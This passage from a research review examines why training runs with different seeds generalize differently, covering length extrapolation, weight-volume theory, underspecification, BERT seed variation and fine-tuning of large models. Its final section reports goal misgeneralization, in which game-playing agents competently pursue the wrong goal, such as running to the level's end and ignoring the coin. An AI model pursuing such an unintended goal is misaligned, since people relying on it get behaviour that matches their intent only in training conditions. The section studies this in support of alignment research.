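The clearest example is matching one type of bracket nested to any depth, which C-RASP predicts to be easy. Only one of the 135 runs extrapolated to size 256, but the prediction counts as correct. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 135 would succeed 93% of the time (1 − 0.98¹³⁵). Almost every run may therefore fail on a task labeled "solved". The label "unsolved" is more informative about reliability, because it means all 135 runs failed.

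The bracket tasks also show how much the search for a good model can matter. Both studies trained on about 8,000 strings of up to about 50 to 65 symbols and tested on strings of up to about 500. Yang and colleagues had good results on C-RASP languages, including brackets nested one or two deep, while none of the models that Altabaa and colleagues trained extrapolated on brackets nested up to four deep. The difference could come from the deeper nesting or from the training procedure, since Altabaa and colleagues gave every run the same 1,120 steps, while Yang and colleagues kept only runs that were perfect in distribution.

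A theory can also correctly predict failure for the wrong reason. Several theories classify parity as hard because the kind of transformer they describe cannot compute it at every length. But in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 65,536 strings of eight bits got about 50–59% of their training examples right, although there are only 256 strings of that length. These models had not learned the task even at the training length, so limits on long inputs cannot explain the failure. Another task, deciding whether a list of connections contains a particular one, also looked impossible when training supplied only the final answer. It became learnable when the question came first and training supplied an answer for every connection in the list.

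### How much room there is for correct weights

Hahn and Rofin's 2024 sensitivity theory deals directly with learning. A task's average sensitivity is the expected number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. On 100 random bits, it is 100 for parity but about 8 for MAJORITY, because a single flip changes the majority only when the vote is nearly tied. If sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, correct weights lie at sharp, isolated points that are hard to find in training.

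Zhu and Chiang measure directly how much room there is for correct weights. They restrict each of a model's D weights to the range from −B to B. The normalized exact-solution volume at length n is the share of all these weight settings that give the right answer on every input of that length:

V(n) = vol(S_n) / (2B)^D

S_n is the set of weight settings in the allowed range that solve the task perfectly at length n, so V(n) is the probability that weights drawn uniformly at random from this range are in S_n.

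Zhu and Chiang proved how fast the volume shrinks on four tasks for transformers of fixed width with one layer and one attention head. Two of the tasks are FIRST, where the model must output the first symbol of a string, and INDEX, where it must output the symbol at a given position. The models multiply their attention scores by log n so that attention stays focused as inputs get longer. For long inputs, the results are accurate to within constant factors.

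| Task and model | Volume as n grows | Reduction from length 51 to 510 | Mean accuracy at length 511 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | constant | none | 100% |
| MAJORITY | 1/(n log n) | about 16-fold | 82.6% |
| INDEX | 1/n³ | 1,000-fold | 59.6% |
| PARITY | 0 | no solution at either length | not trained |
| INDEX, modified model | 1/n | 10-fold | 85.1% |
| MAJORITY, sinusoidal positions | 1/(n³ log n) | about 1,600-fold | 87.5% |

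The accuracies are averages over 20 seeds for models trained on strings of up to 51 symbols. In the first three rows, accuracy is lower where the volume shrinks faster.

A head that favors the first position by a fixed margin still does so in longer strings, so the volume for FIRST doesn't shrink. For MAJORITY, the model has to separate strings with just under half 1s from strings with just over half. At length 51 these proportions are 25/51 and 26/51, a gap of about 0.02, and at length 511 the gap is about 0.002. The rest of the decline in volume, a factor of log n, comes from the scaling of the attention scores. PARITY has no solution once n exceeds the number of hidden units by more than one, because each additional 1 changes the answer and a fixed number of units can produce only a limited number of changes.

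For INDEX, the model must attend to position k for every possible k. Zhu and Chiang write the score of a position at distance d from the correct one, minus the score of the correct position, as

d(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + d²(χk + δ)

where χ, ℓ, φ and δ are combinations of the learned weights. With ideal weights, χ, ℓ and φ are zero and δ is negative, so the score falls off equally on both sides of position k. In a trained model, χ is the source of the error that grows with k², and ℓ adds one that grows with k.

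To keep these effects small for every k up to n, χ must lie in a range proportional to 1/n², and ℓ in a range proportional to 1/n. The other weights can vary within ranges that don't depend on n, so the volume shrinks as 1/n² × 1/n = 1/n³. Going from length 51 to 510 makes the range for χ 100 times narrower and the range for ℓ ten times narrower. In the modified model, the effect of χ no longer grows with k², so only the range for ℓ shrinks as n grows.

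### From volume to the outcome of training

If training picked at random from all weight settings that are correct at length 51, the volumes would give a rough success rate at length 510. Assuming that settings correct at length 510 are also correct at 51, about 1 in 16 MAJORITY models and 1 in 1,000 INDEX models would be perfect at length 510. Twenty seeds would then produce about one perfect MAJORITY model and almost certainly no perfect INDEX model.

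The accuracies are not a direct test of this, because a model can do well on random strings without being exactly correct. At length 511, for example, the correct MAJORITY boundary is at 256 ones. A model that put it at 261 would still be right on about 83% of random strings, close to the observed average, but would not count toward the volume.

The 95% confidence interval for mean accuracy is 77.6–87.5% for MAJORITY and 58.6–60.6% for INDEX. With 20 seeds, these intervals imply a standard deviation between seeds of about 11 percentage points for MAJORITY and 2 for INDEX. The INDEX models therefore failed almost uniformly, while accuracy varied more among the MAJORITY models.

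However, as Zhu and Chiang acknowledge, gradient descent does not choose weights uniformly. Their models start from weights concentrated near zero. At a maximum training length of 51, the weights that determine the position scores start from normal distributions, with a standard deviation of about 0.002 for some and about 0.00004 for others. Training then moves the weights along a path that depends on the loss, and that path may never reach most of the volume.

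The sorting experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues show that the path training takes matters. The scale of one layer's initial weights determined which algorithm nearly every run learned, even though the architecture, and therefore the volume of correct weights, was the same. The volume bounds also hold the model's width fixed, so they don't address Zhao and colleagues' finding that a larger share of runs succeeded in larger models.

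MAJORITY with sinusoidal positions is a counterexample to a simple link between volume and accuracy. Its volume shrinks even faster than for INDEX, but the models averaged 87.5% at length 511, compared with 82.6% for the version without positions. Across five maximum training lengths from 11 to 51, neither version was consistently better. Zhu and Chiang report this as the only exception to their pattern. A possible explanation is that the models learn to ignore positions, which are irrelevant to MAJORITY, even though few weight settings ignore them exactly.

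The modified INDEX model is another reason for caution. At ten times the maximum training length, mean accuracy was 63% for models trained up to length 11, 74% for length 21, 91% for length 31, and about 85% for lengths 41 and 51. The volume shrinks by about the same factor whenever the length increases tenfold, so these models would have done equally well if that factor determined accuracy.

Volume predicts extrapolation more reliably when it is zero, so the theory again does best at predicting failure. FIRST and INDEX have no exact solution for long inputs in models with no positional encoding or a sinusoidal one, and all four combinations of task and encoding scored between 50% and 55% at length 511, close to guessing.

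The analysis also helps predict how well an individual run extrapolates once its weights are known. Zhu and Chiang measured χ and ℓ in 100 trained INDEX models, 20 seeds at each of the five training lengths, and multiplied χ by N² and ℓ by N, where N is the maximum training length. Within each group of 20, models with smaller values tended to be more accurate on longer strings. The rank correlation was −0.655 for χ and −0.516 for ℓ.

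## Can an extrapolating model be recognized or produced without testing it on longer inputs?

Researchers can sometimes tell whether a model will extrapolate without testing it on longer inputs, but only if they already know how good and bad runs differ, either inside the network or on rare inputs of familiar length. In-distribution accuracy seldom helps once it is close to 100%. Some changes to the training setup raise typical accuracy on new inputs, while others mainly make runs more alike, which is not always an improvement.

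### What a high score on familiar data reveals

In-distribution scores differ a little between seeds, but choosing the seed with the highest score brought almost no improvement in an image-classification experiment. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan then scored every network separately on two halves of the test set. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other, so a high score on particular photographs hardly indicated a better classifier.

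The cause is that the runs made nearly independent mistakes. Let ε_i be the share of runs that misclassify photograph i. If mistakes on different photographs are independent, the variance of a run's error rate over n photographs is

Var = (1/n²) Σ_i ε_i (1 − ε_i)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs would vary by only about 0.03 points between seeds. When the networks were trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the estimate rose to 0.52 points, so in-distribution scores do reflect real differences between networks that are still undertrained.

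Fully trained networks showed real differences in accuracy on shifted data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs but 0.257 points on a test set of sketches. Jordan does not know why. Fine-tuning BERT-large, a Google language model, was unstable even without a shift, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points. Apart from such unstable cases, differences in in-distribution accuracy between fully trained seeds are mostly noise, which cannot predict how the networks handle longer inputs.

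D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference.

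For example, β = 0.3 with a ten-day illness and β = 0.7 with a two-day illness both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The later course depends on βD, the number of people each early case infects, which is 3 for the ten-day illness and 1.4 for the two-day one. In the model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% for the ten-day illness and 4.5% for the two-day one. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D, much as the algorithm a transformer learns depends on its initial weights.

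D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. Many genetic variants tend to occur together, so a score that predicts eye pressure can use any one variant from each cluster. They built 1,000 scores with different choices. All did about equally well on British test participants, but they varied much more on participants the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was only 0.135. D'Amour and colleagues also retrained deep networks for photographs, medical images, text and health records, changing only details such as the seed. Held-out scores stayed nearly the same, but in every application the networks differed on stress tests, which probe behavior that ordinary held-out data do not cover.

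Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training data and the intended behavior. One image classifier had such a conflict: it learned to diagnose skin cancer partly from the surgical ink around lesions that doctors already considered cancerous. A new seed would not fix this model, because using the ink improves accuracy on the training distribution. Disagreement between seeds is therefore a sign of underspecification, but seeds can also agree when the task is underspecified. In the question-formation experiments of Qin and colleagues, all 50 seeds failed when the training data contained no statements to copy, although the hierarchical rule fitted every training example.

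### When the two accuracies rise together

Across many image classifiers, in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy very well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, they compared accuracy on the original test set with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers had collected in nearly the same way. When both accuracies were rescaled to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, the models fell almost exactly on a line (R² = 0.995). Models generally did worse on the new photographs, but by a predictable amount. Longer training, more data or different settings moved a model along the line.

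To explain the line, Miller and colleagues analyzed two classes that form clouds of points in d dimensions, with normally distributed noise around each center. The shift multiplies the distance between the centers by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the centers in a random direction. For a linear classifier they proved that

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and the error of the approximation shrinks as 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data gets about 87.5% on shifted data, and one with 99% gets about 94.8%.

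The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the model's weights, and the relationship can break down when someone chooses the shift to expose particular models. The grammar tests violate this condition by design, since they contain only sentences on which the two rules disagree. Fitting a line also requires scores that vary on both axes. The sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues all scored 100% at the training length, so those scores can't be correlated with their scores on longer lists.

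On some image tasks, too, accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumors in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one, and the variation remained after averaging ten runs per model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the original photographs was only weakly related to accuracy on photographs with added random noise (R² = 0.44), but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can make the correlation between familiar and new accuracy negative.

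In-distribution accuracy is therefore most informative when the models span a wide range of scores and the shift is unrelated to what distinguishes them. Experiments on length generalization usually meet neither condition. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead uses the agreement between models to predict accuracy under a shift, which requires the new inputs but not their correct answers. This method could be badly wrong for grammar, because two models that both follow the linear rule agree on every unambiguous sentence and get them all wrong.

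### Signs of a good run at familiar lengths

A researcher who knows what the good algorithm looks like can search for it inside the network. For the sorting models, this only required switching off the second attention layer and testing again at the training length. But Gatmiry and colleagues knew which group to prefer only because they had also tested both on longer lists, and the preference reversed in minimum-finding. Inspection can therefore reduce testing on later runs of a setup already studied, but the original tests are still needed. Inspection also becomes less reliable in larger models. With two heads per layer, the single-stage label no longer predicted failure.

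Runs can also be ranked by internal measurements. In the letter-fetching models of Zhu and Chiang, runs with a smaller value of χ, the main source of error at distant positions, tended to be more accurate on longer strings. If χ and accuracy were normally distributed, the correlation they found would mean that choosing the run with the smallest χ out of 20 gives about two-thirds of the improvement from testing all 20 on longer strings and keeping the best. Measuring χ requires an exact formula for the attention scores, which Zhu and Chiang could derive because their models had one layer and one head.

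Errors made early in training are easy to record and can help predict which algorithm a model will learn. Permutation models that learned parity before the exact order usually ended up with the algorithm that extrapolated less far. To use such errors for prediction, a researcher has to know which ones each algorithm produces and save checkpoints while they are visible. The run must also have settled on an algorithm by then. The grammar runs had not, because any switch to the hierarchical rule came after the training loss had converged.

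A third option is to construct out-of-distribution inputs of the training length that random sampling almost never produces. Lists of 16 consecutive integers exposed the single-stage sorting models. An ordinary test set would not contain such lists, since even a run of six consecutive numbers occurs in only about one in 180,000 random lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 256. A test set would need about 550,000 lists for a 95% chance of including one such run. D'Amour and colleagues describe a related method, the stratified test, which divides an ordinary test set by some feature and compares the scores of the parts. For sorting, that feature could be the number of small gaps in a list.

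Testing a model on constructed inputs doesn't require access to its weights, but the researcher has to guess which inputs become more common as length grows. A wrong guess can lead to picking worse models. Selecting seeds of Weber and colleagues' recurrent networks by accuracy on repeated symbols, for example, would have favored the runs that did worse on longer inputs. The method also needs correct answers for the constructed inputs, which a short program can supply for sorting but not for most questions in ordinary language.

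### Giving matching digits the same position

Researchers can also change the setup to make extrapolating runs more likely. Addition is hard to extend partly because the digits of each column are farther apart in longer sums. In plain text, the two digits to add are 41 tokens apart for 40-digit numbers and 101 tokens apart for 100-digit numbers. Cho and colleagues' method, position coupling, removes this difference by giving all digits in a column the same position number. An attention head can then find the digits it needs using the same relation between position numbers at every length. Cho and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions can in principle add numbers whose length is exponential in the size of its token vectors.

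McLeish and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, align digits in a similar way. Their Abacus embeddings add to each digit a learned vector for its place within its number. The numbers are written in reverse, so every units digit gets the vector for the first place, every tens digit gets the vector for the second, and so on. The vectors for places beyond the training length would normally remain untrained, so they start the count at a random number during training. For the same reason, Cho and colleagues start their position numbers at random, and Zhou and colleagues start their index hints at a random letter.

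Both methods produce models that can add much longer numbers than those they were trained on, but it is less clear whether they reduce the differences between seeds. McLeish and colleagues trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums, but this best result doesn't show how much the runs differed. Cho and colleagues' one-layer models provide stronger evidence, because their median accuracy on 200-digit sums was above 95%, which means at least four of the eight runs succeeded. However, the median depends only on the fourth- and fifth-best runs, so the other three could fail completely without changing it. Cho and colleagues also chose checkpoints by their loss on 200-digit sums, which hides any swings during training. Position coupling therefore probably raises the accuracy of a typical run, but these results don't show that nearly every run succeeds.

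### Narrowing the spread without raising the average

*Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) directly measured the spread between seeds. The network is a recurrent hybrid, not a standard transformer. In each of its three layers, attention covers only the current token and the five before it, and a recurrent memory carries information over longer distances. The memory consists of angles. At each token, the network computes a change and adds it to the angles from six positions earlier.

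The task is to keep a running total modulo 5, so the correct answers for the input 3, 4, 1 are 3, 2, 3. Training sequences had 1 to 40 symbols, with the correct answer supplied at every position. Goo and colleagues compared the basic network with two modified versions. In one, the last layer also attends to the proposed memory changes at the current position and the 40 before it, and uses them to correct the current change by at most 0.05 radians. In the other, the last layer's ordinary attention to the memory covers 40 earlier positions instead of five. All three networks were trained with the same seven seeds, and for each seed they had the same training data and the same initial values for the weights they share.

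The table gives the mean accuracy at the last position and the standard deviation between seeds. Guessing scores 20%.

| Network | Length 40 | Length 80 | Length 160 | Length 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recurrent hybrid | 98.8 ± 0.6 | 69.2 ± 22.4 | 33.3 ± 16.3 | 22.9 ± 5.6 |
| With attention to memory changes | 99.2 ± 0.4 | 70.8 ± 8.3 | 30.7 ± 15.1 | 21.3 ± 3.3 |
| With wider ordinary attention | 99.1 ± 1.2 | 74.8 ± 6.2 | 29.8 ± 14.6 | 23.0 ± 5.8 |

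At length 80, attention to memory changes reduced the standard deviation across the seven seeds by almost two-thirds but left the mean nearly the same. The two worst seeds improved, from 33% to 62% and from 44% to 66%. The other five got worse, and the best score fell from 87% to 80%. Attention to memory changes therefore makes a very bad model less likely for someone who trains only one, but someone who can train seven and test them all at length 80 would do better with the basic network.

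Goo and colleagues chose the limit of 0.05 radians partly because it gave a small spread on the first three seeds, which could exaggerate the effect. But four seeds added later show a similar difference. Their standard deviation was 25.2 points for the basic network and 9.9 with the correction. Wider ordinary attention also reduced the spread and had a higher mean, so the benefit is not specific to memory changes.

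The improvement does not extend to length 160, where all three versions have similar means and spreads. At length 320, the spread is small because nearly every run scores close to chance. The comparison of means at length 80 also depends on the checkpoint. When Goo and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest in-distribution validation loss, the basic network averaged 74.9% and the version with attention to memory changes averaged 71.8%, though its spread was still smaller.

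The correction seems to act mainly during training. Switching it off in the finished models left the mean at 70.6%. Stopping the training signal from flowing back through the correction's inputs lowered the mean to 65.3% and raised the standard deviation to 12.4 points. Goo and colleagues suggest that this extra path helps the network learn which earlier updates affected a later answer, but they don't regard this as established.

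In these experiments, in-distribution results did not reliably predict accuracy on longer inputs. Across the seven seeds, the rank correlation between accuracy at length 40 and accuracy at length 80 was about 0.7 for the basic network and for attention to memory changes, but about −0.4 for wider ordinary attention. Models with the blocked training signal reached 95% validation accuracy slightly earlier on average than those without the block, but did worse at length 80. In a smaller comparison with three seeds, Goo and colleagues widened the ordinary attention in the first layer instead of the last. Accuracy was still 98.4% at length 40 but fell to 19.4% at length 80, no better than guessing.

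### More repetitions than the training data require

Giving a model more steps of computation can improve its out-of-distribution accuracy after its in-distribution accuracy has stopped rising. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this in looped transformers, which apply the same block of weights several times. The training data supplied only final answers and did not specify what each repetition should do.

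The task is to follow a chain of jumps backward through a sequence. Starting from the last symbol, the model finds that symbol's most recent earlier occurrence, moves to the symbol after it, and repeats. In c b a c b a, the first jump goes from the final a to the c in position 4, and the second goes from that c to the b in position 2. Xue and colleagues used four jumps in sequences of 12 symbols. They trained only on sequences in which the visited positions add up to an even number, and tested out-of-distribution generalization on sequences with an odd sum. The test sequences were no longer than the training sequences, so the experiment doesn't measure length generalization.

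Averaged over eight seeds, in-distribution accuracy was close to 100% from about two loops on. Out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising until about 44 loops. When the model also received a signal that identified the current loop, out-of-distribution accuracy rose until about 36 loops.

Xue and colleagues use an extreme example to explain how repetition can rule out wrong solutions, and the same argument works with three items. Suppose the correct rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, but the training data show only the first two cases. A model that answers in one step can fit the data and still send 2 anywhere. If the model must instead reach its answer by applying one internal function four times, and that function maps the three items to themselves, it can fit the data only by sending 2 to 0.

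- If 2 went to itself, the chain would be 0, 1, 2, 2. But four steps on three items always end inside a closed loop, so 1, which is the answer for 0, would have to lie on a loop, and it does not.
- If 2 went to 1, four applications of the function would have to swap 1 and 2. A function that rearranges two items returns both to their places after any even number of applications.
- If 2 goes to 0, the internal function can be the correct rule itself, since four steps around a circle of three are the same as one.

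Only the correct rule remains, even though the internal function can be any function. Xue and colleagues prove that, for suitable numbers of items, most large numbers of repetitions work, though not every number does.

They also analyze models in which a shortcut remains available no matter how many times the computation repeats. If repetition makes the model's step-by-step part more capable but not the shortcut, a penalty on complicated solutions can gradually shift the model toward the step-by-step part. In one numerical example, increasing the repetitions from one to eight reduces the loss on new inputs from at least 0.81 to at most 0.056, while the loss on familiar inputs stays below 0.006.

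Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on problems about the roots of polynomials, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. They varied the maximum number of tokens the model could write per problem during training. Accuracy on new polynomial problems peaked at a limit of 256 tokens, but accuracy on a different topic, evaluating arithmetic expressions, kept rising with higher limits. The pattern remained when every model could write up to 4,096 tokens at test time. The evidence is limited, with three seeds and 100 validation problems per topic.

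With limits of 128 and 256 tokens, the average reward stayed near zero until the responses suddenly became much shorter, and the models then learned to answer with little intermediate reasoning. With a limit of 4,096, responses grew longer throughout training. A researcher could notice this difference in the training curves as a warning sign without any out-of-distribution test, but it distinguishes between training settings, not between seeds within one setting.

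Xue and colleagues caution that more repetition may not help if a shortcut survives it and the training method does not discourage that shortcut. Running 44 loops also takes about 22 times as much computation as running two. In-distribution accuracy levels off at two loops, so it cannot be used to tell how many are enough. Choosing the number would require a small out-of-distribution validation set, like the one Csordás and colleagues recommend for choosing checkpoints.

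## Do the findings carry over to large pretrained models and to trained goals?

The differences between runs carry over to some fine-tuned language and image models. Copies of one pretrained model can score almost the same on familiar examples but differ by more than 60 percentage points on new ones. The evidence on trained goals comes mostly from agents that play simple video games. Across seeds, these agents consistently learned goals that matched the intended one only on the training levels.

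### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier that turns BERT's output into one of the three answers.

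On new examples from MNLI, the collection that supplied the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples, and the copies were either all right or all wrong on 72%.

The out-of-distribution test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words, for example that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

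Unlike the best addition and sorting models, no copy of BERT fully succeeded. The best copy scored 55% across all the kinds of sentence on which this shortcut fails, and guessing scores 50%. On some kinds, all the copies failed almost equally. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, but every copy scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences like this one. Comparing the copies' answers would therefore reveal a problem with swapped sentences but not with passive ones.

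McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different weight settings give a similarly low training loss, so the starting weights and the data order determine which one a run reaches. They expect the copies to vary even more if each were also pretrained separately.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used the same models to test whether these settings form separate regions. They took two trained models, mixed their weights in varying proportions α, and measured the loss of each mixture on in-distribution examples. The barrier between models A and B is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding average of the two models' losses:

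barrier = max_α [ L(αA + (1 − α)B) − (αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)) ]

For example, if two models each have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway mixture of them has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.3. Juneja and colleagues measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the path between two models and found two groups, with low barriers within each group and higher ones between them.

The larger group did better on swapped sentences but relied more on another shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies every clause inside it (for example, that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies that the artist slept). The groups differ more in which shortcut they favor than in whether they use one. Weber and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in recurrent networks, where runs that did better on longer inputs tended to do worse on repeated symbols.

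Juneja and colleagues also tracked models during training on a different task, recognizing duplicate questions. With longer training, some models near the border between the two groups moved into the better one, but models near the center of either group became more firmly part of it. Early checkpoints might therefore reveal a model's final strategy, whereas in the grammar tasks any switch to the hierarchical rule came late. Group membership explains only part of the spread on HANS, and the two groups' in-distribution scores also differed somewhat.

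### Two clusters in image models

Image models show a clearer split. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) took networks that had already learned to match images with captions and trained them to decide whether a picture contains two identical objects or two different ones. They trained each network on a single kind of object, such as random squiggles, then tested it out of distribution on handwritten characters, textured shapes or photographs.

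A transformer trained on squiggles did best, with a median accuracy of at least 96.7% on each new kind of object. Four of its five runs were nearly perfect on all three kinds, but the fifth was substantially worse on all of them. The second-best setup, an older type of image network trained on handwritten characters, had two poor runs out of five. No other setup's runs split this way on all three kinds. All runs of a setup started from the same weights, so only the order of the training examples could have made them differ.

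The median gives no sign of the failed run. One failure in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 70%, so the experiment shows that such failures occur but gives little information about how common they are.

### Fine-tuning large language models in 2026

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-weight model that operates websites from screenshots to correct specific mistakes on simulated sites. Results varied most for clicking a "Remote" filter on a job site, which the original model hardly ever did because it treated the filter as already on.

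In ten runs, the rate of correct clicks clustered around 9% and 80%. A statistical test for more than one cluster gave p = 0.07. Sahu and Pandey treat this as rejecting a single cluster, but it is only suggestive by the usual threshold of 0.05. With five runs, the same test gave p = 0.38, so a smaller study would have missed the pattern.

They combined three independently collected batches of training data with eight seeds to estimate how much each factor contributed to the variation. The shares in the table are calculated from the squares of the standard deviations because variances add.

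| Source of variation in clicking the filter | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Which batch of training data | 0.26 | 48% |
| Differences that neither batch nor seed explains | 0.22 | 34% |
| Seed | 0.12 | 10% |
| Which test screens | 0.10 | 7% |
| Repeating the test on the same model | about 0 | about 0% |

The seed mattered much less than the batch of data, though three batches give only a rough estimate. Some of the variation remained unexplained. One setup, trained twice without changes, produced the right click 5% of the time and then 86% of the time. Fixing the seed may therefore not make a large model's results reproducible. Csordás and colleagues had seen a smaller effect of this kind on COGS, where the type of graphics processor changed the result.

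After a score of 0 out of 14, Sahu and Pandey claimed in an earlier draft that changing the model's weights could not teach it this click. They had done too few runs to support the claim, and they withdrew it when further runs with the same method succeeded.

Unlike the longer inputs in the length experiments, the test screens here came from new attempts at the same tasks, so the runs already differed on inputs like those in training. The experiment shows that large-model training can produce two kinds of run, as it did with the partly reinitialized Qwen models, but not that scores on familiar inputs hide the difference. The split was also specific to one model, since a second model with 7 billion weights learned the same click in 71–100% of cases, with no failed runs.

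Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-weight Qwen model to write out its reasoning in Greek. Three seeds of one setup scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a Greek benchmark. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured from single runs. The worst run scored lower partly because of formatting, since 41% of its answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

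The same three runs all wrote their reasoning almost entirely in Greek, with median lengths between 132 and 152 words. This is probably because every reasoning example in the training data was in Greek, so no run could fit the data without learning to reason in Greek. Kirouane and Petrocheilos caution that the share of Greek cannot vary much when it is close to 100%. Three runs are also too few to estimate the true spread precisely. Their estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

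Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found more stable results. They trained several base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, then tested them on subjects absent from the training data. The accuracy of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems. Scores and response lengths were relatively stable across seeds. However, each benchmark averages over many kinds of question, so runs could get the same score and still differ on particular kinds, as runs did on COGS.

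Their results also depended on training time. After one pass through the data, performance on other subjects had improved little or fallen. Over eight passes it usually dipped at first, then recovered and rose above the starting level. For the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,560 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass over all 20,480. With a high, constant learning rate and 16 passes, performance fell again, even on mathematics. Accuracy on new subjects can therefore rise and fall as a large model is fine-tuned, though these curves are much smoother than those of the unsettled grammar runs.

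### Learning the wrong goal

A model can fail by sorting a long list incorrectly, but it can also fail by remaining competent and using its abilities for something other than the intended task. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this second kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results instead of showing it correct answers.

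In their main example, the agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

They call this goal misgeneralization. In their definition, the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its behavior looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like unguided action. To make this precise, they compare two probabilities of a trajectory τ, the record of the agent's situations and actions:

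Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) > Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The left side is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is optimizing some reward function R, averaged over possible reward functions. The right side is its probability under a policy d, a fixed way of choosing actions, averaged over policies not optimized for any goal. The weights η express how plausible each reward function or policy is before the trajectory is observed. Goal misgeneralization requires the left side to be larger on average.

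Running to the coin and running to the right end earned the same reward on every training level, just as the lookup table and the general rule returned the same letter for every training row in the INDEX example. Training on more levels of the same kind would not have separated the two goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the reward was correct, because the agent received it only for collecting the coin. Specifying a goal perfectly is therefore not enough to ensure that a system learns it.

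When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin much more often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in a level. In the grammar experiments too, 1% of the training sentences could change the rule that models learned.

A wrong goal can also survive some contradicting evidence. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese near the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese could appear anywhere within a small region there, the agents still navigated partly by location, and they kept doing so until the region was quite large. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line. The training data did not indicate whether color or shape mattered, but when the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a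 red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

The sorting algorithms varied with the seed, but Langosco and colleagues report that the wrong-goal behavior was consistent across seeds. The closest parallel is the question-formation experiment without any statements to copy, where the models from all 50 seeds failed.

### The alignment argument in five premises

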